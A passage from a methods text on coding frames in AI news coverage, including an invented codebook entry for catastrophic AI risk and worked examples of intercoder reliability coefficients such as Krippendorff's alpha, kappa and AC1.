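The most direct way to measure frames is to describe each one in the codebook and ask coders which of them an article contains. Matthes and Kohring see two dangers in this. First, the researcher may have based the frames on an impression from reading a few articles. They cite studies in which the only explanation is that the frames "emerged from the analysis" or that the researchers read carefully. Second, coders learn to see the issue through the list and tend to push articles into the categories they know, so they may miss new frames. In either case the researcher risks measuring frames that come from the reader and not the text, which Matthes and Kohring call "researcher frames" and "coder frames".

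A coder who has just learned a category named "Frankenstein's monster" may apply it to an article reporting that a chatbot's abilities surprised its makers, when without the category they might have seen a story about unreliable testing. Agreement between coders doesn't rule out this kind of error, since two people trained with the same list may misread the article in the same way.

Matthes and Kohring propose that coders record the elements of a frame separately, rather than coding whole frames, and that a computer then look for elements that tend to occur together. They tried this on 1,000 New York Times articles about biotechnology from 1992 to 2001, reusing codes from an international project. Topic and main actor stood for Entman's problem definition, the actors whom an article held responsible for risks and benefits stood for the cause, and the types of risk and benefit stood for moral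 judgment. The data had no variable for remedies, so the researchers used positive and negative judgments of biotechnology, assuming that criticism implies a call to stop. This is a weak substitute, because a critic may only want better labeling.

They turned each category into a yes-or-no variable and dropped those that occurred in 5 percent or fewer of the articles. They then ran a hierarchical cluster analysis, which starts with each article in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger least increases the differences within groups. The researcher stops before a merger that would increase those differences by a large amount. For 1992 to 1996, going from four groups to three raised the measure of these differences by 105 and going from three to two raised it by 210, so they kept three, which they named Economic Prospect, Genetic Identity and Research Benefit. For 1997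 to 2001 they kept six, including a new and more critical one about genetically modified food.

When coders record specific elements instead of whole frames, they can't push an article towards a frame they don't know they are coding, and a new frame can appear without anyone having predicted it. Coders also tend to agree more about specific elements than about general impressions. In a test across twelve countries, agreement was 0.82 for the type of risk and 0.68 for negative evaluation, but the coders read only two articles. Matthes and Kohring did not have anyone code the same articles for whole frames, so their study gives reasons to expect better reliability but does not measure the improvement.

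The method still depends on the researcher's judgment, because someone has to choose the variables, decide when to stop merging groups and name the results. In the later period the stopping point was much less clear, because going from six groups to five added 69 and going from five to four added about the same, 72. Some groups look more like topics than frames. In the genetically modified food group, 92 percent of the articles had food and farming as a topic, while few articles in most other groups did. Matthes and Kohring criticize word-clustering methods for finding story topics instead of frames, but their own method partly does the same when topics are among the variables.

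Comparing periods is also risky because the computer may divide the articles differently in each one. Economic Prospect fell from 38 percent of articles to 11 percent, but part of that fall probably comes from the different grouping rather than from declining business optimism. Health benefits appeared in 40 percent of the earlier group and 2 percent of the later one. Many articles of the earlier type may have ended up in a new group, Biomedical Prospects, which also centered on companies and made up 13 percent. A researcher who wants to measure a trend can cluster both periods together or count the elements directly.

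A more basic objection is that a frame may be more than the sum of its parts. Matthes and Kohring reply that if something else signals a frame, researchers should state it and measure it. That is a sound rule for a codebook, but an article-level code cannot record everything. In the earlier example, the codes "company" and "job losses" would occur together even though the executive never mentioned jobs. Kunjar and colleagues knew of the coder-frame problem and still had people code whole frames, repeatedly comparing the text with the coders' interpretations. For a large study of AI news, coding elements seems the safer choice, because the researcher can combine them into frames later and readers can see how.

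### From nuclear power to AI

Many schemes for AI news derive from research on nuclear power. In 1989, the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani published a study of how American media had interpreted nuclear energy. *Communicating Climate Change* (Nisbet, 2009) describes how other researchers extended their categories to food and medical biotechnology and then to the dispute over evolution. Nisbet and Scheufele condensed the results into a general list in *A Typology of Frames Specific to Science-Related Issues*. Zai and colleagues drew on that list and on Semetko and Valkenburg's generic frames for their study of AI. The table matches the main categories as closely as possible.

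| Nuclear power (Gamson and Modigliani) | Science in general (Nisbet and Scheufele) | AI (Zai and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Social progress | Progress |
| Not cost-effective | Economic development and competitiveness | Economic consequences |
| Runaway | Pandora's box, Frankenstein's monster or runaway science | Boon and bane |
| Public accountability | Public accountability and governance | Public accountability |
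| Soft paths | Third way or alternative path | None |
| Devil's bargain | None | None |
| None | Morality and ethics | Ethics and morality |
| None | Scientific and technical uncertainty | Scientific and technical uncertainty |
| None | Conflict and strategy | None |

The earlier category "not cost-effective" was an argument against nuclear power, while the more general "economic development" covers arguments on either side. Nisbet insists that a frame is not a position, because any frame can include supporting, opposing or neutral arguments. Opponents of climate policy used the economic frame to warn of the policy's costs, and environmentalists later used it to promise green jobs. A codebook that adopts these general categories therefore needs a second variable for position.

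Using the same categories lets researchers compare studies. A thesis by Obozintsev applied the science list to AI stories in three newspapers and on one cable network, and found that social progress and Pandora's box were the most common frames. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues found both frames in a survey of the American public (*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*), which is some evidence that the categories match how people other than researchers think about AI. But categories with the same names may not measure the same thing in every study. Matthes and Kohring describe a study that reused Semetko and Valkenburg's frames and found that the yes-or-no questions formed six groups instead of five.

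A frame list can miss frames when it is applied to a new topic. Graves-Sandriman objects that the science list was designed for science-based technologies and not for computing, and says the same of a separate set of four frames for nanotechnology news (progress, regulation, conflict and generic risk). Graves-Sandriman developed categories from British news articles about generative AI, and one of them, "Human-Like", has no counterpart in the table. Climate news had earlier included a public health frame that Nisbet's list did not include.

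Existing categories can also fit the coverage badly. Zai and colleagues place international competition under economic consequences, so an article about a military race to build AI would count as economic, while CSET would count it under "Competition". The devil's bargain, in which society accepts a technology's benefits now and harm later, no longer appears, although it fits the argument that a country must build dangerous AI before its rivals do. The "boon and bane" frame includes predictions of both paradise and extinction. Zai and colleagues can separate the two because they also record the position, but a later user who copied only the frame names could not tell whether AI news had become more hopeful or more frightened.

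### A sample codebook entry

A researcher interested in extinction therefore needs a more precise category. The entry below is an invented example of how to write one.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Name | Catastrophic risk from AI |
| Unit | One news article, including its headline |
| Codes | 1 = present, 0 = absent. Code this separately from all other risks. |
| Definition | The article raises the possibility that AI will cause, or help people to cause, a million or more deaths, the collapse of civilization, or a permanent loss of human control over society. |
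| Include | Human extinction; AI systems that take power and that people cannot stop; wars or attacks using AI, if the article mentions deaths on this scale. Words such as "humanity" or "millions dead" are enough. Include articles in which someone rejects the possibility. |
| Exclude | Job losses, bias, fraud and false information, however many people they affect; accidents and attacks on a smaller scale; figures of speech such as "an AI apocalypse for travel agents"; films and novels, unless the article applies the plot to real AI. |
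| Borderline case | A tester reports that a chatbot gave partial instructions for growing a dangerous virus. The article does not mention how many people could die. |
| Ruling | Code 0. The coder should not supply the scale. Code 1 if the article mentions a pandemic. |
| Stance, if the code is 1 | Mainly supports the possibility, mainly rejects it, or neither |

Three invented headlines, coded on their wording alone, show how the rules work. "AI could end humanity, warn scientists who built it" receives a 1, with a supporting stance. "AI will wipe out half of office jobs, bank chief warns" receives a 0 because the entry excludes job losses, although a keyword search for "wipe out" would have returned it. "AI extinction fears are a fairy tale, says robotics professor" receives a 1, with a rejecting stance. Without the stance variable, an increase in such rebuttals would look like growing alarm.

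The ruling on the virus is open to argument. Many readers would think of a pandemic, so coding the article 0 misses part of what it conveys. But coding it 1 would require coders to decide which dangerous viruses could kill a million people, and they would probably disagree. The researcher gives up some validity for reliability, and anyone who uses the resulting figures can see where. The entry also counts passing mentions. Requiring the risk to be a main subject would exclude them, but coders would then have another judgment to make.

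A code of 1 for a warning of extinction records only a problem, one of the four elements of a frame in Entman's definition. Two articles could both receive this code even if one recommends halting AI development and the other recommends that a friendlier country develop it faster. To distinguish these as two frames, the coding scheme also needs variables for cause, moral judgment and remedy.

### Piloting and training

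A codebook that seems clear to its author usually isn't clear to others, so researchers first test it in a pilot, a trial round of coding on a small set of texts. Disagreements between coders show which definitions to revise. *Achieving Reliability*, a textbook chapter, gives an example in which two coders agreed on 14 of 16 segments of text, and both disagreements involved the categories "system" and "team".

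Suppose two coders try the catastrophic-risk entry on 50 articles and disagree about six. Four of these articles mention "mass casualties" without a number, which the entry does not cover, so the researcher has to add a rule. In the other two, one coder missed a sentence near the end, so the coders need to read more carefully, and rewriting the definition would not help. The researcher should pick some pilot articles by searching for terms such as "extinction", because if one AI article in a hundred discusses catastrophic risk, a random set of 50 has a 61 percent chance of containing none. Articles selected this way are for improving the rules, and the formal reliability test needs a different sample.

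Coders will still disagree in some cases because the category is hard to judge. *Achieving Reliability* contrasts transparent features of a text, such as the mention of an author's name, with opaque ones, such as whether a speaker is deliberately lying. Van Enschot and colleagues advise splitting a hard judgment into steps, which can help. For catastrophic risk, coders could first mark whether the article mentions deaths caused by AI, then whether the deaths reach the required scale, and finally whether the article supports or rejects the possibility. The researcher can then see at which step coders disagree.

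Training usually consists of reading the codebook together, coding practice articles separately and discussing the differences. In these discussions, coders may settle a case and remember the answer without anyone writing it down. Their agreement then depends partly on the conversation, and a new coder or a language model working from the codebook alone would not reproduce it. The researcher can guard against this by adding every ruling to the codebook and having someone who took no part in the discussions code from it. Keeping coders unaware of the expected result also helps, since a coder who knows that the researcher expects more fear in coverage after ChatGPT's release may find it.

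The pilot also shows which categories to merge, split or drop. Researchers can merge categories after coding but can't split them without rereading the articles, so it is safer to start with fine distinctions. The biotechnology coders recorded 39 topics and 41 actors, which Matthes and Kohring later reduced to nine and four. Merging makes sense when coders confuse two categories and the research question doesn't depend on the difference. But merging raises agreement even if the coding hasn't improved. If the researcher in the textbook example merged "system" and "team", agreement would rise from 14 of 16 to 16 of 16. Merging hopeful and fearful predictions about AI would also raise agreement, but the merged category couldn't measure fear.

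A category is worth splitting when it contains things that could change separately. Zai and colleagues' public accountability frame includes both calls for regulation and calls for teaching digital skills. A researcher who wants to know whether newspapers increasingly demand AI laws would have to separate the two, because a campaign for computer lessons in schools could otherwise look like pressure for legislation.

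Some categories go unused. In the biotechnology data, for example, no article held the public responsible for risks or benefits. Before dropping such a category, researchers should check whether it is truly empty or merely rare in a small pilot. Matthes and Kohring's 5 percent cutoff is reasonable for forming clusters, where rare variables contribute little. But in a study of AI news, the same cutoff would remove catastrophic risk in any year when only one article in a hundred discussed it, and the researcher could no longer measure its growth from that level.

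## Testing and calculating agreement between coders

Once the researcher has piloted the codebook and no longer expects to change it, a formal reliability test measures how consistently different people apply it. If the coders agree closely enough, the researcher can divide the remaining articles among them, because it should matter little who codes which article.

### Designing the test

Coders have to work independently. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, requires that they not communicate about the task and that they work only from the same written instructions. Another researcher should also be able to replace them with people of similar background. Two authors who have argued about AI risk for a year share ideas that are not in the codebook. Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2002), in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, advise researchers not to act as coders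 if possible. The researcher also has to describe the coders' training well enough for someone else to repeat it.

The test articles should be a random sample of the articles in the study. If the researcher picks typical ones, the coders will meet few borderline cases and will agree more than they would on the full set. Lombard and colleagues recommend a pilot test on about 30 units, then a final test while the coders work through the full set. The researcher should publish the result of the final test, which should include at least 50 units or 10 percent of the total and rarely needs more than 300.

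Each variable needs its own coefficient, because coders may agree about an article's topic but disagree about its tone. When coders mark every category as present or absent, each category is a separate variable with its own coefficient.

The number of test articles depends on how common the category is. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide from the makers of a text-coding program, gives sizes that Krippendorff took from a formula by Bloch and Kraemer. For two coders and four equally common categories, the researcher needs 139 units to test for a minimum alpha of 0.800 at the 5 percent significance level, and 81 units for a minimum of 0.667. The version of the formula that yields both figures is:

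N = 2z² × [(1 + α)(3 − α) ÷ (4p(1 − p)(1 − α)) − α]

Here α is the minimum, p is the share of units in the category, and z is 1.645 for the 5 percent level. If a category applies to 5 percent of articles, the formula gives 560 articles for a minimum of 0.800. For catastrophic risk, which appears in one article in a hundred, it gives about 2,700. A sample of 300 would contain about three such articles. If a sample contains none and both coders correctly record its absence, they agree on every article, but alpha is 0 by definition, as Krippendorff (2006) explains in *Bootstrapping Distributions for Krippendorff’s Alpha for coding predefined units*. This convention is reasonable because the test provides no evidence that the coders would recognize the category.

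Having two people read 2,700 articles is impractical for most projects, but the researcher can sample articles on rare topics more heavily. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 AI articles discuss catastrophic risk, and that a search for words such as "extinction" returns 500 articles, including 80 of the 100. The researcher draws 250 test articles at random from the 500 hits and 250 from the other 9,500. The test includes about 40 articles on catastrophic risk, compared with about five in a simple random sample of 500. To estimate agreement for the whole collection, the researcher must count each sampled hit as 2 articles and each of the other sampled articles as 38. One disagreement among the others counts as much as 19 among the hits, so the estimate is less precise than a sample of 500 would suggest.

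### Stability, reproducibility and accuracy

A test of agreement between coders measures what Krippendorff calls reproducibility. He distinguishes it from stability, which is whether one coder assigns the same codes when coding the material again, and accuracy, which is whether the codes match a trusted standard.

Stability is weaker evidence of reliability than reproducibility or accuracy, because people can repeat their own misreadings. A coder who takes every mention of regulation for a mention of risk will probably do so again next month. Accuracy would be the strongest evidence, but measuring it requires correct codes for comparison, and a researcher who had those for every article would not need coders. Krippendorff therefore recommends reproducibility as the usual measure. Accuracy becomes practical when researchers compare a machine coder's output with codes that people have already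 assigned.

Agreement that coders reach by discussion does not show that their coding is reproducible. If two coders disagree about 20 of 100 articles and then settle on a code for each, their final codes match on all 100, but they would also match if the coders had started with 50 disagreements. The discussion may have uncovered the better reading, or the more senior coder may have prevailed. As with unwritten rulings made during training, another pair of coders could not reproduce the result from the codebook alone.

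Discussion is still useful after the test, when the researcher needs a single code for each test article. Lombard and colleagues also accept a majority vote among an odd number of coders, a ruling by an expert, or a random choice between the coders' decisions. In their own study of 200 articles, two members of the team independently coded 128 of the articles, and the team settled disagreements by random choice. Whichever method researchers choose, they have to calculate the coefficient from the codes recorded before any disagreements were resolved.

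Repeating the test can also make agreement look better than it is. Van Enschot and colleagues observe that coders often need several rounds to reach a sufficient coefficient, although journals expect them to need only one. Further rounds are legitimate if the researcher improves the codebook between them, but some of the improvement in scores is due to chance. If a category applies to half the articles and the true alpha is 0.75, a test on 100 articles has about a 28 percent chance of giving 0.80 or more. Over five tests with the same codebook, the chance that at least one reaches 0.80 is about 80 percent. Readers can allow for this if the researcher reports every round.

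### Checking for drift

Coders who pass a test may apply the rules differently a few months later, because they get tired or grow so used to warnings about AI that they stop noticing mild ones. Researchers can detect this drift by having the same person code the same content again, which an open textbook from eCampusOntario describes as a check for stability. They mix some early articles into a later batch without telling the coder which they are, then compare the old and new codes.

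The direction of the changes matters as well as their number. If a coder changes 10 of 50 codes, five from "no risk" to "risk" and five the other way, the coder is probably careless or the rule is vague. If nine of the 10 change from "no risk" to "risk", the coder has probably started applying "risk" more widely. Agreement between coders can't replace this check, because two people who share an office may drift in the same direction and still agree.

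If coders work through the articles by date, a gradual change in their coding habits looks like a trend in the news. Coding the articles in random order limits this problem because the change then affects every year about equally.

### Two coders and one hundred articles

Suppose that two coders judge whether each of 100 AI articles mentions a risk. They agree on 80 articles and disagree on 20.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
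|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| Coder A: no | 8 | 50 | 58 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the number of articles on which the coders agree divided by the total:

(30 + 50) ÷ 100 = 0.80

Percent agreement includes agreement that would have occurred by chance. Two coders who chose at random between two equally likely categories would agree on about half of the articles. With three such categories they would agree on about a third, so percent agreement also favors coding schemes with few categories.

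Most other coefficients correct for this in the same way. They subtract the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divide by the largest improvement on chance that was possible:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The coefficients differ in how they define chance. One early measure, S, assumes that coders who guess would use all categories equally often, so chance agreement with two categories is 0.50 and S is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.60. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, by Artstein and Poesio, points out that a researcher can raise S by adding categories that nobody uses. If the codebook also offered "unclear" and neither coder ever chose it, chance agreement would fall to one third and S would rise to 0.70, even though no codes had changed.

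Scott's pi, published in 1955, estimates chance agreement from how often the coders used each code. The two coders assigned 200 codes in all, of which 42 + 38 = 80 were "yes" and 120 were "no". If each code were a random draw from these proportions, both coders would say "yes" with probability 0.40 × 0.40 and both would say "no" with probability 0.60 × 0.60.

chance agreement = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52

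pi = (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.583

Cohen's kappa, from 1960, uses each coder's own proportions. Coder A said "yes" 42 percent of the time and coder B 38 percent.

chance agreement = (0.42 × 0.38) + (0.58 × 0.62) = 0.5192

kappa = (0.80 − 0.5192) ÷ (1 − 0.5192) = 0.584

Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement between coders. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) first arranges the codes in a coincidence matrix, which counts pairs of codes instead of articles and ignores which coder assigned which code. Each article contributes two pairs, one in each order, so the 30 articles that both coders marked "yes" produce 60 yes-yes pairs, and each of the 20 disagreements produces one yes-no pair and one no-yes pair.

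| | Yes | No | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| No | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The observed disagreement is 40 of the 200 pairs, or 0.20. The disagreement expected by chance is the probability that two codes drawn at random from all 200 differ. The chance of drawing a "yes" and then a "no" is 80/200 × 120/199, because only 199 codes remain after the first draw. The opposite order is equally likely.

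expected disagreement = 2 × (80 × 120) ÷ (200 × 199) = 0.4824

alpha = 1 − (0.20 ÷ 0.4824) = 0.585

Alpha is slightly higher than pi because pi calculates chance agreement as if the first code drawn were replaced before the second is drawn, and alpha does not. The difference is negligible in large samples but can matter in small ones. In one of Krippendorff's examples, two people judge ten items and agree on six, which gives an alpha of 0.095 and a pi of 0.048. By either measure, 60 percent agreement can be little better than chance.

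### Where kappa differs

Kappa was almost identical to pi in the example because the disagreements were nearly balanced, 12 one way and 8 the other. If coder A had instead coded "yes" and coder B "no" in all 20 cases, coder A would have 50 "yes" codes and coder B 30. Percent agreement, pi and alpha would not change, but kappa's chance agreement would fall to (0.50 × 0.30) + (0.50 × 0.70) = 0.50. Kappa would therefore rise to 0.60, even though the coders would now differ systematically about what counts as a risk.

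Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, reject kappa for content analysis partly for this reason. Artstein and Poesio find the result less paradoxical. In their account, pi and alpha estimate how often any two coders would agree by chance, while kappa estimates it for the two who did the coding. Alpha or pi is therefore the better choice for a researcher who wants to know whether the codebook would work for other coders. Kappa remains more common in many fields, and *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff’s Alpha agreement coefficient* (2022) describes kappa and its variants as dominant despite their known shortcomings.

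### More coders, missing codes and ordered categories

Pi and kappa in their original forms are for two coders and categories without an order. Alpha also works for larger teams, for articles that some coders skipped and for codes that are ranks or numbers. The general formula is:

α = 1 − (Do ÷ De)

Do = [sum of o(c,k) × d(c,k)] ÷ n

De = [sum of n(c) × n(k) × d(c,k)] ÷ [n(n − 1)]

Do is the observed disagreement, and De is the disagreement expected by chance. The sums run over every ordered pair of values c and k. o(c,k) is the number of c-k pairs in the coincidence matrix, n(c) is the number of times the coders used the value c, and n is the total number of codes that can be paired with at least one other code.

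The remaining term, d(c,k), is the difference function, which sets how serious it is for one coder to choose c and another k. It depends on the level of measurement:

- Nominal: d is 0 if the codes match and 1 if they differ.
- Ordinal: d = [n(c) + … + n(k) − (n(c) + n(k)) ÷ 2]², where the first sum includes every rank from c to k. Two ranks are far apart if the coders used the ranks between them often.
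- Interval: d = (c − k)², so a gap of two steps counts four times as much as a gap of one.

Krippendorff illustrates the formula with four coders and twelve units. A dash marks a missing code.

| | Coder A | Coder B | Coder C | Coder D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Unit 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Unit 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Unit 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Unit 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
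| Unit 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Unit 8 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Unit 9 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Unit 10 | – | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unit 11 | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 12 | – | 3 | – | – |

Seven of the 48 possible codes are missing. Unit 12 has only one code, which cannot be paired and is excluded, so 40 codes remain. Units with more codes produce more pairs, so the calculation divides each pair's weight by one less than the number of codes for that unit. This makes every remaining code count once, however many people coded the unit.

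The coders disagree about only three units. In units 2 and 8, one coder differs by one step from the other three. In unit 6, the four coders chose four different values. In the nominal calculation, unit 2 produces 12 ordered pairs, six of them mismatched. Each pair has a weight of one third, so the unit contributes 2 to the total disagreement. Unit 8 also contributes 2 and unit 6 contributes 4, for an observed disagreement of 8 ÷ 40 = 0.20. The interval calculation squares the gaps between values. Units 2 and 8 still contribute 2 each, but unit 6 contributes 13.3, which makes the observed disagreement 17.3 ÷ 40 = 0.43.

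| Level of measurement | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.743 |
| Ordinal | 47.3 | 256.1 | 0.815 |
| Interval | 0.43 | 2.87 | 0.849 |

The observed disagreement more than doubles between the nominal and interval calculations, yet alpha rises. The expected disagreement rises even more, because two codes drawn at random from this set are often several steps apart, while the coders were usually within one step of each other. (The ordinal figures are large only because the distances are in numbers of codes, and the scale cancels out in the division.)

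The correct level of measurement for calculating alpha depends on the variable. Topic is nominal even if the codebook numbers its categories. If medicine is 1, regulation is 2 and the military is 5, interval alpha would treat confusing medicine with the military as sixteen times as serious as confusing medicine with regulation, although the numbers are arbitrary. For an ordinal variable such as tone, the choice of level can change the conclusion. In Hayes and Krippendorff's example, five coders rated 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale, from presenting a political challenger as a sure loser to presenting them as a likely winner. Ordinal alpha was 0.760, but nominal alpha was only 0.477, because most disagreements were between neighboring points on the scale.

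A high ordinal alpha is not enough if the study reports the share of articles in each category. Coders who often confuse "neutral" with "negative" make small errors on the scale, but those errors affect the percentage of negative articles. Researchers who plan to report that percentage should also recode "negative" as a yes-or-no variable and calculate alpha for it.

### How certain is the coefficient?

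A coefficient from 100 articles is an estimate, and a different 100 would have produced a somewhat different figure. Alpha has no simple theoretical distribution, so Krippendorff estimates the uncertainty by bootstrapping. A computer draws pairs of codes at random from the data already collected, putting each back after the draw, until the new sample is as large as the original. It calculates alpha for that sample, using the original expected disagreement, and repeats the process, ideally 20,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the results form the confidence interval.

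For the 100 articles above, most new samples would have between 12 and 28 disagreements, so the 95 percent confidence interval for alpha is about 0.42 to 0.75. About 81 percent of the samples would give an alpha below 0.667. In Hayes and Krippendorff's example, the interval was 0.708 to 0.808. The estimated probability that the true alpha was below 0.800 was 95 percent, and that it was below 0.700, about 1 percent.

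Many statistical programs print a test of whether agreement is better than chance, but this test is of limited use because coders can do significantly better than chance and still disagree too often for anyone to trust the data.

The bootstrap draws from codes by the same people, so its interval does not fully show how much the result would change with different coders. It also draws pairs of codes instead of whole articles. Pairs from the same article tend to be alike, and five coders produce ten of them, so the interval is probably too narrow when many people code each article. Krippendorff (2016) reports in *Krippendorff's alpha bootstrapping implementation* that an earlier version of the algorithm gave odd results for very sparse data. A corrected version replaced it in October 2016. Researchers who used the earlier version on sparse data may want to rerun the calculation.

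### How much agreement is enough?

Krippendorff advises treating a variable as reliable if alpha is at least 0.800, drawing only tentative conclusions if it is between 0.667 and 0.800, and discarding the data if it is lower. With the same mix of codes as in the example, the two coders would have reached 0.800 only if they had disagreed about nine or fewer of the 100 articles, and 0.667 only if they had disagreed about 16 or fewer. They disagreed about 20, so the researcher should revise the definition of risk and test it again on new articles.

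An alpha of 0.500 means that the coders disagreed half as often as they would have by chance, and an alpha of 0.800 means that they disagreed one fifth as often. ATLAS.ti misleadingly explains 0.800 as meaning that 80 percent of the data is coded better than chance. Its comparison of 0.500 to tossing a coin is also misleading, because coin tossing would give an alpha of about 0.

The evidence for the cutoffs is thin. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.8 figure to Krippendorff's 1980 textbook, where he observed that correlations between hand-coded variables "tend to be insignificant" when reliability is lower. The reasoning is that coding errors obscure real relationships, so a researcher with unreliable data will usually fail to find them, but this holds only if the errors are random.

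Systematic coding errors can produce false relationships in the data. Reidsma and Carletta simulated 3,000 items with known correct labels, added coding errors and trained a program to predict the labels. When the errors were random, the program's predictions matched the correct labels more closely than they matched the coders' labels. When the simulated coders overused one label, the program learned to overuse it too and appeared more accurate than it was, in some cases even when kappa was above 0.8.

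Two coders can agree closely enough to pass a reliability test and still create a false trend in a study of AI news. Suppose coder A marks 44 of 100 articles as mentioning a risk, and coder B marks 35 of those 44 and no others. They disagree on nine articles and alpha is 0.81, which passes. If coder A then codes all the articles from before ChatGPT and coder B codes all the later ones, mentions of risk will appear to fall from 44 to 35 percent even if the coverage never changed. Researchers should therefore check the direction of the disagreements even when alpha is high. Giving each coder a random share of the articles from each period prevents the false trend.

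Other scales are more lenient. In 1977 the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch labeled kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and above 0.80 "almost perfect", but they offered no evidence for these boundaries. The labels also vary between guides. UCSB Library's *Intro to Intercoder Reliability* (2025) calls 0.41 to 0.60 "fair" and 0.61 to 0.80 "moderate". The example's 0.585 could therefore be rated moderate, fair or unusable, depending on the scale used.

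Such labels are even less informative because they ignore sample size. The statistician Kilem Gwet notes in a chapter published by AgreeStat that a coefficient of 0.50 is "moderate" on every benchmark scale, although with ten units, two coders and two categories it is not significantly different from zero. Krippendorff's cutoffs are also conventions, but they are stricter and specify what the researcher should do with the data. Researchers can reasonably adjust them according to how serious an error would be, provided they do so before seeing the results.

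### Common reporting mistakes

Lombard and colleagues examined 200 content analyses from 1994 to 1998 and found that only 69 percent reported any reliability figure. Of those that did, 41 percent gave a figure for at least one specific variable, and 38 percent left out the size of the test sample. The problems lasted, and *Mistakes and How to Avoid Mistakes in Using Intercoder Reliability Indices* (2015) found that authors in two major communication journals had persistently misused coefficients over 30 years, for example by choosing one that did not suit the number of coders or the level of measurement.

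Reporting one average for all variables is a particularly harmful mistake. Suppose alpha is 0.92 for topic, 0.90 for source, 0.81 for tone, 0.85 for risk, 0.84 for benefit and 0.42 for frame. The average is 0.79, which looks nearly good enough, but the frame data are unusable. If the study's main finding is about frames, the average hides the most important figure. Reporting that alpha ranged from 0.42 to 0.92 is more honest but still doesn't show which variable failed.

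Some researchers report a correlation between coders or Cronbach's alpha, but neither measures agreement. Cronbach's alpha measures consistency and is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha despite the similar name. If coder A rates three articles 1, 2 and 3 for alarm and coder B rates them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is perfect although the coders never gave an article the same rating. The name "kappa" can also mislead. Artstein and Poesio explain that Fleiss's kappa, the version for several coders, is actually an extension of Scott's pi. A report therefore has to name the exact coefficient.

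Percent agreement is acceptable alongside a chance-corrected coefficient such as alpha, but not as a replacement for it. Lombard and colleagues accepted any variable with an alpha of at least 0.70 or, failing that, percent agreement of at least 0.90. Under that rule they accepted a code for whether a study had used the term "simple agreement", on which their coders agreed 97 percent of the time with an alpha of −0.006. Only two articles had used the term. Researchers disagree about low coefficients for rare categories, and Gwet's AC1 is one proposed alternative, but here the high percent agreement came almost entirely from articles to which the code did not apply.

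A coefficient should also describe the data that the researcher analyzed. If some categories were merged after coding, the relevant alpha is for the merged categories. Researchers have little reason to omit these figures now that free programs can calculate them. The Content Analysis Guidebook Online's *Reliability in Content Analysis* lists several, including ReCal, which runs in a web browser, and KALPHA, an add-on for the statistical packages SPSS and SAS that also produces bootstrapped intervals.

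## Rare categories and the dispute over chance correction

Suppose two coders read 100 AI articles and disagree about four of them. If the category is rare, and they agree on two "yes" articles and 94 "no" articles, alpha is 0.48 and Krippendorff would discard the data. If the category is common, and they agree on 48 "yes" articles and 48 "no" articles, alpha is 0.92 and the data easily meet his standard. Percent agreement is 96% in both cases. AC1, which Gwet designed to avoid this effect, is 0.96 for the rare category and 0.92 for the common one. The choice of coefficient can therefore determine whether a study may report on a rare category such as catastrophic risk.

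### Where the numbers come from

Alpha divides the observed disagreement, 0.04 in both cases, by the disagreement expected by chance. In the rare case, the coders used "yes" for 8 of the 200 codes and "no" for 192. In the common case, they used "yes" and "no" 100 times each.

expected disagreement (rare) = 2 × (8 × 192) ÷ (200 × 199) = 0.077

alpha = 1 − (0.04 ÷ 0.077) = 0.48

expected disagreement (common) = 2 × (100 × 100) ÷ (200 × 199) = 0.503

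alpha = 1 − (0.04 ÷ 0.503) = 0.92

Randomly shuffling the codes among the articles would produce roughly 8 disagreements in the rare case and 50 in the common one. Four disagreements are therefore about half the number expected by chance in the rare case, but only about a twelfth in the common one.

AC1 has the same form as pi and kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) gives the estimate for two coders and two categories as 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of "yes" codes.

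chance agreement (rare) = 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.077

AC1 = (0.96 − 0.077) ÷ (1 − 0.077) = 0.96

chance agreement (common) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.50

AC1 = (0.96 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.92

Scott's pi, which is nearly identical to alpha here, uses 2q(1 − q) as the expected disagreement, whereas AC1 uses it as the expected agreement. In the rare case, pi therefore attributes 92 of the 100 possible agreements to chance, and AC1 attributes 8.

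Feng and Zhao (2016), in *Do Not Force Agreement*, explain Gwet's formula as the product of two numbers. The first is 1/2, the probability that two people who guess between two categories will agree. The second is q(1 − q) ÷ 0.25, where q is the share of "yes" codes, and it estimates how often coders guess. It is 1 when the codes split evenly and 0.15 when 4 percent are "yes". Gwet (2015), in *On Krippendorff’s Alpha Coefficient*, reasons that people who guess spread their codes evenly over the categories, so a lopsided set of codes suggests that they guessed little. But an even split can also come from the articles. If coders record whether each article names ChatGPT, and half the articles do, nobody needs to guess, yet AC1 estimates chance agreement as if both coders had guessed about every article.

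### The case against alpha

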